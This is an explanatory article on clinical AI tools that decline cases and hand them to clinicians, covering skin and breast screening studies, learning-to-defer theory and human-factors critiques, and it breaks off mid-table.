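# Human factors in handing cases from AI tools that decline to decide to clinical staff

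## What happens when a clinical AI tool declines a case

Hospitals and screening programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical images, estimate risks and suggest diagnoses. Some of these tools decide only the cases on which their output looks reliable and leave the rest to doctors, nurses or other staff. Abstention means that a tool gives no answer on a case, or on one question within a case. When the decision then passes to a person, the abstention is called a deferral, and the case that person receives is called a declined case. A handoff is the transfer of a case, its information and the responsibility for it from one party to another.

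Designers build in abstention largely because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. A wrong answer cannot mislead a clinician who never sees it, so designers use selective prediction, which shows a model's output only when it is judged reliable enough. Withholding an output, often described as a safe way for a tool to fail, is safe only if the patient still gets a correct decision in time without the tool's help.

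### One referral, from camera to clinic

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a skin cancer tool from Skin Analytics, is a well-documented example from England's National Health Service (NHS). A general practitioner who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to an urgent pathway, which should confirm or rule out cancer within 28 days. A healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer then photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying skin lens, and uploads the images. The software assigns the lesion to one of seven classes, from melanoma to benign. A benign label can end the urgent referral, and the patient gets the result with advice on what to watch for, according to guidance from NICE, which evaluates treatments and devices for the NHS (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, 2025). If the label is cancer or pre-cancer,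 an NHS dermatologist reviews the case on screen and decides on a plan.

When a photograph is too poor to analyse, the software returns no classification. This happened with 208 of 1,230 lesions, about one in six, in the first three months of DERM's use in a hospital department in the North West of England (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026, *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*). An independent dermatologist then reviewed the images remotely and chose between discharge and a clinic appointment. At the clinic, another dermatologist examined the skin directly and could discharge the patient, arrange a further review or take a biopsy for the laboratory to diagnose. One bad photograph could therefore take up two specialists' time while the 28 days continued to run.

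The same department also had a dermatologist check every discharge that the software proposed. Dermatologists remotely reviewed 311 lesions that the software had classified, and they sent 80 to clinic. Four of the lesions that the software had labelled benign proved to be cancers. The software had misclassified these four rather than declined them, and deferral can prevent such errors only if the model's confidence is also low.

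### Why a tool declines

Most of the technical literature is about low confidence, where a case goes to a person if the model's score falls in an uncertain range. DERM instead reports the more severe type when a lesion has features of more than one. For example, Earnshaw and colleagues say the software might label a lesion a melanoma when it has a 95% chance of being a harmless mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma. This approach is cautious, and the tool did pick up 95.3% of cancers among biopsied lesions. But the dermatologist receives a firm label where a different design would have sent a notice of uncertainty, and the label matched the exact laboratory diagnosis for only 28.6% of 318 biopsied lesions.

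Tools also decline cases because the input is unusable, which is common in retinal screening for diabetic eye disease. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of a US regulatory record, lists three possible outputs for one such tool: disease detected, disease not detected, and insufficient image quality. A scoping review, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, found that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable across deployed systems. It also cites a study in which the software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist only 16%, so a person could read many of the images the software declined. The opposite failure, accepting poor images, is harder to spot, and a tool that never declines may simply have a weak check on its input. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, the software flagged no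 image as poor, while human quality checkers judged 68 of them (18.6%) ungradable. When the researchers excluded the poor images from the analysis, the number of patients whose disease the software had missed fell from five to three.

Some patients fall outside the group for which regulators approved the tool. DERM is for adults and does not cover lesions wider than 2.3 cm, ulcerated or previously biopsied lesions, lesions under hair, tattoos or scars, or those on the palms, soles, genitals or mucous membranes. Patients with four or more lesions are also ineligible. In the company's own NHS data, about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible. The software should never run on these patients, so they have no confidence score, and a person or booking system has to identify them beforehand.

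Finally, a rule may reserve the case for people, however confident the model is. NICE recommends that a healthcare professional review every DERM assessment of a patient with black or brown skin. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* repeats the requirement for the three-year period of evidence gathering because these patients make up few of the cases, although the tool's performance in them has looked similar so far. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. The software still classifies these lesions, but it cannot discharge the patients. British law goes further with X-rays. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the radiation regulations require a human signatory on every report, so no tool may issue one alone.

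The reason a tool declines a case matters to whoever picks it up, but a bare instruction to refer the case to a clinician leaves that reason out. Low confidence is some evidence that the case is hard, while a case that a rule reserves for clinicians may be easy. A blurred image gives the clinician little information about the disease, but it does give some, because cataracts spoil retinal photographs and patients with ungradable images are therefore not a random sample.

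### What the clinician receives

In the simplest form of deferral the whole case moves. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of NHS screening, examinations that the software could not process kept the usual two human readers, so the fallback was a routine that staff already knew. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a simulation on past examinations, had a different arrangement. Two thresholds divided the examinations into confidently normal, confidently suspicious and uncertain. The suspicious and the uncertain ones both went to a radiologist, without the AI's classification. The radiologist in that scheme takes over the case and the responsibility but cannot tell, from the referral alone, whether the software found something or found nothing it could use. (A separate warning covered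 the confidently suspicious examinations.)

A tool can also withhold one finding and show the others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with hospital patients' records and a model that scored three possible causes of acute respiratory failure: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three. Where the experimenters withheld a score, the clinician read "the model defers to you" in its place, next to the remaining scores. The clinician then has to fill one gap in a partly completed answer, which is a stranger position than having no AI at all.

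In the third form, the case joins a priority list. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eleven studies of software that sorts chest X-rays, two of which used classes such as normal, non-urgent and urgent. A person still reads the abnormal films, but the software influences how soon. If it classes a serious case as non-urgent, the harm is a delay, which a count of correct readings may not show.

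Language models can also ask for more information before deciding. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes asking from deferring in its tests on synthetic cases. It scores a deferral as a non-decision rather than a correct action, on the grounds that no clinically validated standard exists for when deferral is appropriate and that a needless deferral could delay care or add to clinicians' work.

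An alert gives clinicians the software's result, so it is not a deferral, although the two can look alike. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German breast screening programme in which a "safety net" alert fired on 3,959 of 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists saw the alert in 2,233 of these and accepted it in 1,077, and 204 of the women had breast cancer.

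When an AI tool declines a case, the clinician who receives it has no AI reading to consider, unlike an arbiter who settles a disagreement between a human and an AI. In breast screening where AI replaces the second reader, such disagreements go to arbitration, a further human review that local rules may also require in other cases. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 50,000 women, and 8,732 cases needed arbitration. The arbiters correctly overruled many of the AI's needless recalls, but they sided with the wrong reader when they overruled it on some women whose cancers were found later.

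### Coverage, the threshold and the team's errors

Coverage is the share of cases that the tool decides itself. It is set by the confidence threshold, the cut-off score that determines whether the tool decides a case or abstains. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores reliably reflect the chance of error, also lowers the error rate among the cases the tool decides.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule of this kind for a task outside medicine, spotting animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras. The model scores each image from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal. A person decides when the score falls between two thresholds, and the model's answer stands otherwise. The researchers searched for the pair of thresholds with the highest overall accuracy, subject to a cap on the share of images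 going to people, since human time is limited. On past data, a single volunteer was right on 96.1% of images and the model on 97.2%. Choosing perfectly between the two would have given 99.4%. The researchers settled on deferring 1% of images, which is a coverage of 99%.

Coverage, the share of cases a tool decides without a clinician, varies widely in clinical studies. In the chest X-ray studies that Vasilev and colleagues reviewed, software sorted between 15.0% and 99.8% of films without a radiologist, with a weighted average of 42.3%. The software missed a third of the abnormal films (1,011 of 3,033) in the study with the highest coverage, and 13 of 3,307 in the study with the lowest. The threshold explains only part of the difference, because the first study drew on the general population, where nearly every film is normal, and the second on hospital patients.

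Once the tool has split the cases, the errors of the human and the AI together are a weighted sum:

team error = coverage × AI error on kept cases + (1 − coverage) × human error on declined cases

In an invented example, an AI tool receives 1,000 cases. It decides 800 of them (coverage 0.8) and gets 24 wrong, an error rate of 3%. It declines the other 200, which go to clinicians. If the tool had decided those too, it would have got 46 of them wrong, or 23%, for a total of 70 errors.

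| Who decides the 200 declined cases | Errors on the 800 kept | Errors on the 200 declined | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, with no deferral | 24 | 46 | 70 |
| Clinicians who are right 90% of the time | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Clinicians who are right 75% of the time | 24 | 50 | 74 |

With the better clinicians, deferral removes more than a third of the errors. With the worse ones, the team does slightly worse than the AI alone, even though the tool behaves identically and declines the same 200 difficult cases. The break-even point is 77%. The difference between the team's error and the AI's solo error is (1 − coverage) multiplied by the gap between human and AI error on the declined cases, because the kept cases cancel out. Deferral therefore reduces errors only if people beat the AI on the declined cases, and coverage affects only the size of the gain or loss.

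A clinician's ordinary accuracy is the wrong value for the human term because declined cases are not an ordinary mix. Nash and colleagues warn that taking normal X-rays off radiologists' lists may leave them with a disproportionate number of complex or subtle findings, more fatigue and a higher risk of error. It also matters whether the developer measured clinicians' accuracy while they were working with the AI. Bondi and colleagues point out that most earlier work assumed that people judge a case the same way inside a human-AI team as outside one. The formula also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a needless biopsy, and it doesn't count a correct decision that arrives too late as an error.

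Some people see deferral as a safety measure in itself, because it sends the cases that a model is likely to get wrong to someone more likely to get them right. Others see safety as a property of the whole work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools, physical setting and organisation that together produce care, and think deferral only changes where in that system an error can happen.

Azad and colleagues sum up the first view in the phrase "first-class safety mechanism", which Jabbour and colleagues quote in order to question it. The same view underlies learning to defer, which trains a rule to send each case to the model or to a person, whichever is more likely to be right. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) presents the method as a way to cut the number of cases experts must review while keeping more oversight than a fully autonomous tool would allow.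 *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence scores in medical AI, takes the second view, that deferral moves error elsewhere without removing it. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns business software rather than medicine, accordingly counts human review as part of the system under test. Before any ward uses the tool, developers can use stored data to estimate coverage and the AI's error rate on the cases it keeps. But the two views differ over the human error rate on declined cases, which depends on who is on duty and what reaches them.

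## The case for deferral as a safety measure

Models and clinicians tend to make mistakes on different cases. A model may do well on thousands of routine images but fail on a rare presentation that its training data hardly covered. A clinician may recognise that presentation at once, yet overlook something small on a routine image. If each case went to whichever was more likely to judge it correctly, the pair would make fewer errors than either would alone. This is the strongest argument for treating deferral as a safety measure, and it holds even if the model is better overall, as long as clinicians are better on some cases that the tool can identify in advance.

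In a hypothetical clinic, half the cases are common presentations and half are unusual. The table shows the share of cases each judge gets right.

| Who decides | Common cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| The clinician | 85% | 90% | 87.5% |
| The better judge for each kind of case | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |

Routing cuts errors to 75 per 1,000 cases, from 125 with the clinician alone, without improving anyone's skill or changing the model.

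### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

The idea of letting a classifier abstain goes back to C. K. Chow, who from 1957 studied how a machine could lower its error rate by rejecting some cases. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) describe the usual form of Chow's reject option as background to their own method. It assigns a constant penalty c to every rejection. If an error has a penalty of 1 and p is the model's probability for its most likely answer, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the model should answer only when p is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.1, it answers when it is at least 90% sure.

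This calculation accounts for the person who takes the rejected case only through the constant c, as if that person handled every case equally well. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the constant with the next decision-maker's actual performance and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a melanoma detector that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under the reject option, it would pass such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty, because deferring would make an error more likely. It should defer more often than its own confidence would suggest when the doctor knows a disease well.

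Madras and colleagues also proved that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every example. An expert who was perfect, or equally fallible on every case, would meet that condition, but few clinicians are either. By the same reasoning, if a doctor's judgements are skewed against one group of patients, a less biased model should defer less often on that group. The researchers tested the method on partly synthetic data with three simulated decision-makers: one accurate, one strongly biased and one whose accuracy varied between subgroups. The combined system did better with learning to defer in each scenario, though no human decision-makers took part.

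### The loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag wrote the objective in the form that most later work uses. A classifier h proposes an answer, a rejector r decides who answers, and the loss is the average error of whoever did:

L(h, r) = E( 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} · 1{m ≠ y} )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | What the model receives about the case, such as an image |
| y | The true answer, such as the diagnosis that a biopsy confirms |
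| m | The expert's answer |
| h(x) | The classifier's answer |
| r(x) | The rejector's decision: 0 keeps the case with the model, 1 defers it |
| 1{…} | 1 if the statement in the braces is true, and 0 if it is false |
| E | The average over cases and over the expert's answers to them |

Only one term of the sum applies to each case. If r(x) = 0, the loss is 1 when the classifier is wrong, regardless of the expert's opinion. If r(x) = 1, the loss is 1 when the expert is wrong. Averaged over many cases, the loss is the team error from the previous section, and coverage is the share of cases where r(x) = 0.

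The rule that minimises the loss is short:

h\*(x) = the answer y with the highest probability P(y | x)

r\*(x) = 1 if P(m = y | x) ≥ the highest P(y | x), and 0 otherwise

The tool defers when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. P(y | x) is the probability that y is the true answer given the model's input, and P(m = y | x) is the probability that the expert will be right on a similar case. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.7 and radiologists are right on 80% of similar films, the tool defers. It would answer if the model's probability were 0.55 and radiologists were right on only half of similar films.

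Ideal routing can never be worse than the model alone or the expert alone. It sends each case to whichever has the lower error rate on that case, so its average error rate cannot exceed that of either one. It does better than both when the model is more accurate on some cases and the expert is more accurate on others. The expert can also have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history or a physical examination, and can then outperform even the best possible classifier limited to the model's inputs.

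The general version of the loss weights each kind of error separately, so a missed melanoma can count for more than a needless biopsy. It can also account for the expert's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) does this by adding a fixed penalty, β, for every consultation. If each error has a penalty of 1, the tool then defers only when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by at least β. This is one way to avoid sending staff cases where they would add almost nothing.

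In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and minimising the loss directly is computationally hard. Mozannar and Sontag addressed this by treating "defer" as one more possible answer beside the diagnoses. Training raises the model's score for the true diagnosis on every example, and raises its score for "defer" on examples where the expert was right. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the optimal rule. The training set must contain the input, the true answer and an expert's decision for each case.

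Training the classifier together with the rejector, which decides when to defer, lets a model of limited capacity specialise. A simpler method trains the model on its own, estimates the expert's confidence separately, and compares it with the model's. The model may then use capacity on cases the expert would have handled anyway. But joint training ties the model more closely to the expert whose decisions it learned from, and in the chest X-ray experiments with joint training, that expert was synthetic.

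### CoDoC: routing on past decisions

Few hospitals can retrain a commercial product. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research therefore built CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), which leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and learns only when to use it. For each past case, CoDoC trains on the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's interpretation, and the truth as established by a biopsy or other follow-up (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It needs no images, and a few hundred examples are typically enough.

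It uses these records to estimate, for each range of scores, whether the model or the clinicians were right more often. It accepts the model's answer where the model did better, typically at very low and very high scores, and otherwise defers to the clinicians. This rule is optimal when the score is the only information used about a case. Two patients with the same score are therefore routed the same way, even if one has a condition that clinicians recognize easily and the other has one that they often miss.

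On data from UK breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading with arbitration, at the same rate of missed cancers. Clinicians would have had 66% less work. On chest X-rays used to decide who needs a tuberculosis test, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial models the researchers tried, at the same miss rate.

The researchers computed all of these results from past decisions. Where CoDoC would have deferred a case, they used the opinion that clinicians had already recorded. Those clinicians had seen the case among the ordinary ones, with no tool removing the easy cases and no notice that a model had declined to answer. The calculation shows that the model and the clinicians made different enough errors for routing to improve results, and that a simple score could exploit much of the difference. It does not show how the same clinicians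 would read the remaining third of the cases with the tool in use. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the work as purely theoretical and say that providers still need to understand how clinicians interact with AI.

### AITIC: a prospective trial in Córdoba

AITIC (Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Program in Córdoba) tested a similar division of labour on new patients. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Nature Medicine, 2026) reports results for 31,301 women screened routinely between March 2022 and January 2024. Some had ordinary digital mammograms and others had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

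The trial applied two strategies to every woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination independently and without AI. In the AI strategy, commercial software called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. It labelled examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and no radiologist read them. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. They could see what the software had marked, so they had more information than a deferral alone would give.

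| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Individual readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

With the AI strategy, the number of readings fell by 63.6% and detection rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that, of the 252 cancers found by either strategy, 54 were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by the standard one. This is good evidence for the premise that different ways of reading lead to different mistakes.

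It is less clear that deferral produced the gain. Leaving an examination unread can save work and prevent a needless recall, but it cannot find a cancer. The additional cancers must have come from the examinations that radiologists did read, where they had the software's support and fewer normal images around the suspicious ones. Of the 24 cancers that only the standard strategy found, the software had classed 11 as low risk, so nobody in the AI strategy looked at them. The other 13, more than half, were missed after the handoff, by two radiologists reading with AI support.

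An earlier study of software that filters out low-risk examinations supports the same conclusion. For that study, the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists lower detection and recall rates with filtering than with conventional double reading. Detection was 8.19 per 1,000 against 8.60, and recall was 2.81% against 3.60%.

Some of the publicity has overstated the AI strategy's advantage. In *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), the manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with Transpara to 54 missed without it. The 11 are only the cancers in unread examinations, while the 54 are all the cancers that the standard strategy missed and the AI strategy found. The comparable figure for the AI strategy is 24, which is still lower than 54. ScreenPoint Medical also states that neither the software's US clearance nor its European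 certificate covers autonomous use.

The AITIC trial clearly failed on recall. A noninferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand, which in AITIC was a relative difference of 5%. Recalls rose by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). Even the lower end of that interval is beyond the margin, so a larger trial would probably not have changed the result. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* wrongly reported that the recall rate had achieved noninferiority.

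The increase amounts to roughly 220 more women recalled and 30 more cancers detected. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the additional recalls were about as likely to find cancer as the usual ones. A screening programme might reasonably accept this, but the extra recalls are still a burden on the women and on the clinics that assess them. The rise came from ordinary mammography, where the recall rate went up by 1.3 percentage points and detection by 1.6 per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, both stayed about the same, while readings fell by 65.5%.

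Local rules may have contributed too. The Córdoba programme has no arbitration and recalls a woman if either reader wants to, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study there. If the software makes even one radiologist suspicious, the woman is therefore recalled. Arbitration might prevent some of these recalls, but it might also dismiss some true cancers.

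### What the paired design can show

Every woman served as her own control, so differences between groups of women cannot explain the results. The design also lets researchers trace individual cancers through both strategies, as with the 24 and the 54, whereas two separate groups would have allowed them to compare only totals.

AITIC does not show how radiologists behave when low-risk examinations are actually removed from human reading, because people still read those examinations in the study. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, lists one group of participants, no masking, and double reading of all cases with and without the software. A radiologist working under the AI strategy could know that two colleagues would read the same images in the standard way. That might make the radiologist more relaxed about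 letting a doubtful case pass, or keener to find what the others would miss, and the paired data cannot separate either effect from the effect of the software.

No one's working day got shorter either, because the two strategies together required 85,370 readings, over a third more than the programme would normally have done. The 63.6% saving is the share of readings that the AI strategy would have avoided if it had run alone. It does not measure time, and the examinations left for people were not typical. About 21 in 1,000 of them contained a cancer that one of the strategies found, compared with 8 in 1,000 overall.

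The design also prevented the researchers from assessing interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. If the standard readers find a cancer that the AI strategy missed, the woman is treated, and no one learns how much harm the miss would have done. A randomised trial can follow each group separately. MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,915 women reviewed in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. But a radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so its result does not necessarily apply to a programme in which radiologists do not read most examinations.

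### Auditor models that hide poor predictions

Selective prediction also suits tools that only advise a clinician, who still decides every case. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) used a second model, the auditor, to choose which advice to withhold. The auditor predicts either that the first model has made an error or is highly uncertain.

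Brown and colleagues used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. Each simulated clinician started with a real clinician's recorded decision and changed it only if the model predicted a worse outcome. The simulated clinicians always accepted such a warning for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had five or more chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. The researchers based these rules on published studies of how clinicians respond to computer alerts and on advice from an emergency physician.

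The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a patient who had the bad outcome was rated as higher risk than one who did not. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column shows the best result from three auditors in each row, which makes suppression look slightly better than it is.

| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | Clinician sees all predictions | Clinician with suppression |
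|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

At discharge, where the clinicians were better than the model, showing every prediction worsened their performance, and suppression recovered most or all of the loss. At triage, where the model was better, suppression removed some of its help. Suppression beat all the alternatives only at discharge in Nashville. At discharge in Boston, the hospital would have done best with no model. This pattern is what one would expect from the optimal rule.

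The simulation may also overstate how safe it is to withhold advice. When the auditor hides a prediction, the simulated clinician makes exactly the decision in the record, but a real clinician might wonder why the prediction is missing. Brown and colleagues raise the possibility that clinicians who learn that a missing prediction means an unreliable model will trust the predictions they do see even more. If the auditor then fails to adapt as the patient population changes, it will show wrong predictions to clinicians who have stopped questioning them.

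### The chest X-ray result

In late 2026, Yesil said in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* that handing difficult scans back to radiologists reduces classification errors by up to a third. The research behind the article first appeared in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025). Their model checks each X-ray for four conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs, and consolidation, where material such as pus fills the air spaces. It can abstain on one condition and still answer on the others.

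One of their two methods uses entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is. If the model gives a condition probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.97 at p = 0.6 and 0.29 at p = 0.95. The researchers set a cut-off from the distribution of entropies, either one for all conditions or one for each, and the model abstains when the entropy is above it.

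Yesil reports a gain in balanced accuracy of 0.07 to 0.09 at 70% coverage on one large public dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of diseased and healthy cases that a model classifies correctly. ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), the project's own summary of a revised manuscript, gives a gain of 0.04 to 0.09 and reports that the benefit held on two further datasets. The 0.04 figure matters if a hospital cares most about the condition with the smallest gain.

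Either way, the gain is in the model's accuracy on the answers it kept. The other 30% went to a hypothetical radiologist whose errors were not counted, so the reduction Yesil reports covers only the model's errors.

Even the improvement on kept cases depends on the model being less certain about the cases it is likely to get wrong. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that combine several kinds of clinical data and found that selective prediction could fail because the models were often uncertain when they were right and confident when they were wrong, especially about conditions rare in the data. Common summary measures could hide the problem. A hospital can at least check for this before using a tool by comparing the model's scores with known outcomes for each condition separately.

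### The clinician as a fixed quantity

The human term in the rule, P(m = y | x), is harder to check. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* defines the expert as "a fixed predictor", and Madras and colleagues treat the decision-maker as a fixed black box. CoDoC estimates the clinician's accuracy from past readings, and the auditor study estimates it from past decisions. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that most research on learning to defer assumes an expert's reliability is constant, although fatigue alone can change it.

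The case for deferral therefore depends on the clinician's accuracy on declined cases being both known and stable. To know it, someone must measure it on the kind of case the tool will decline, with the staff who will receive those cases. Madras and colleagues suggest that decisions pooled from many people could stand in for a particular person's, because people's errors follow common patterns. Pooled decisions may be good enough to train a first version, but junior doctors on a night shift are not representative of the profession. For accuracy to remain stable once the tool is running, clinicians must judge a declined case as they would have judged it alone, and as well at the end of a shift as at the start.

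In the invented clinic at the start of this section, the tool defers the unusual cases because clinicians get 90% of them right. Suppose that figure drops to 65% once the clinic starts using the tool, because the clinicians are rushed or because they read a case differently when the tool has declined it. The tool and clinicians together are then right on 80% of all cases, which is worse than the 82.5% the model would get right with no deferral. The tool would keep deferring the same cases, because its estimate of the clinicians' accuracy, learned from the old records, is still 90%.

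## The case that safety depends on the whole work system

In the calculations so far, every declined case reached a clinician, and only the clinician's accuracy was uncertain. People who hold the sociotechnical view, that safety is a property of the whole work system, think this leaves out much of the danger. They accept that abstention makes the device safer, but argue that the patient benefits only if someone notices that the case is undecided, finds time for it, sees the patient before the disease gets worse and reaches the right answer.

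The chance of a safe failure, with a correct decision in time, is a product in which each term assumes that the previous step went well:

chance of a safe failure = P(the case reaches someone able to decide) × P(it does so in time) × P(that person is right)

If the three probabilities are 90%, 70% and 90%, only 57% of declined cases end safely, even though the clinician who makes the final decision is good. The formula for team error in the first section includes only the last of these probabilities.

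Accuracy studies often leave out the patients for whom the earlier steps failed. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, assessed how well software detected diabetic eye disease among people whose photographs were gradable. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* excluded patients who did not attend the follow-up screening. Both exclusions make sense for measuring how well the software reads a photograph, but a clinic is also responsible for the excluded patients.

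The sociotechnical view comes largely from human factors research, the study of how people work with tools and with each other. Asan and Choudhury (2021), in *Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence Applications in Human Factors Health Care*, argue that developers have focused on accuracy, speed and data handling and neglected how clinicians, patients and AI interact. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, add that a more capable system can increase the need for skilled staff. They point to aviation, where crews who mostly supervise automation have struggled to keep track of the situation and take back control.

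### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London. It is mainly about industrial process control, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody has thought about supporting. A tool that declines cases can similarly leave clinicians with an assortment of cases the software could not handle, such as blurred photographs, odd anatomy and patients outside the approved group.

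Bainbridge then considers the moment when the operator has to take over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator arguably needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But automation leaves the operator less skilled, because skills fade without practice, and taking over adds work just when the process is hardest to control.

The operator may also lack context. Someone who controls a plant by hand has a mental picture of its current state, made up of predictions and decisions they have already made rather than raw dial readings. Building this picture takes time, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over suddenly must act on very little information. The closest medical parallel is probably a hospital ward, where a doctor who has followed a patient for days knows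 much more than one who receives a declined case in the middle of the night. Reading a retinal photograph requires less background, so this part of the argument is weaker for screening.

Bainbridge concludes that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by removing the easy parts. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also reports that other writers had found it was no longer enough to give people and machines the tasks that each does best. That approach does not explain how the two should work together, or how the people will keep up their skill and motivation. The optimal deferral rule in the previous section divides work on the same principle, using probabilities instead of a list of strengths, so it is open to the same objection.

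Parts of the paper nevertheless support deferral. Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. She also thinks that when a computer is given decisions because it makes them better than people do, a person cannot check those decisions in real time. A clinician who must approve every AI output has something like this job, whereas a clinician who receives a declined case can decide it directly. Bainbridge also wants automatic systems to "fail obviously", as a tool does when it reports that it has no result instead of confidently giving a wrong label.

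Her remarks on shutting a plant down explain why the same abstention can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine should stop it automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so someone or something has to stabilise it. A patient's disease likewise continues after a clinical tool abstains. Diabetic eye disease usually allows weeks for a second look, while a patient with sepsis may have hours.

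Bainbridge drew on studies of plant operators and had no data on clinicians. Her ironies are good reasons to expect trouble in a hospital, but they do not show how much.

### A declined case in the SEIPS model

Human factors researchers often describe health care with the SEIPS model, named after the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Pascale Carayon and colleagues published it in 2006. In the model, the elements of the work system together shape the process of care, which affects patients and staff. The organisation should then use the results to change the work system. A 2013 revision added the external environment, such as regulation and funding, and put more emphasis on the work patients do themselves.

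The table applies the model to a skin photograph that DERM, the skin cancer software in the first section, cannot classify because the image quality is too poor.

| Element | What affects the outcome |
|---|---|
| People | The skill of the person who took the photograph and of the dermatologist who reviews it, and whether the patient can easily come back |
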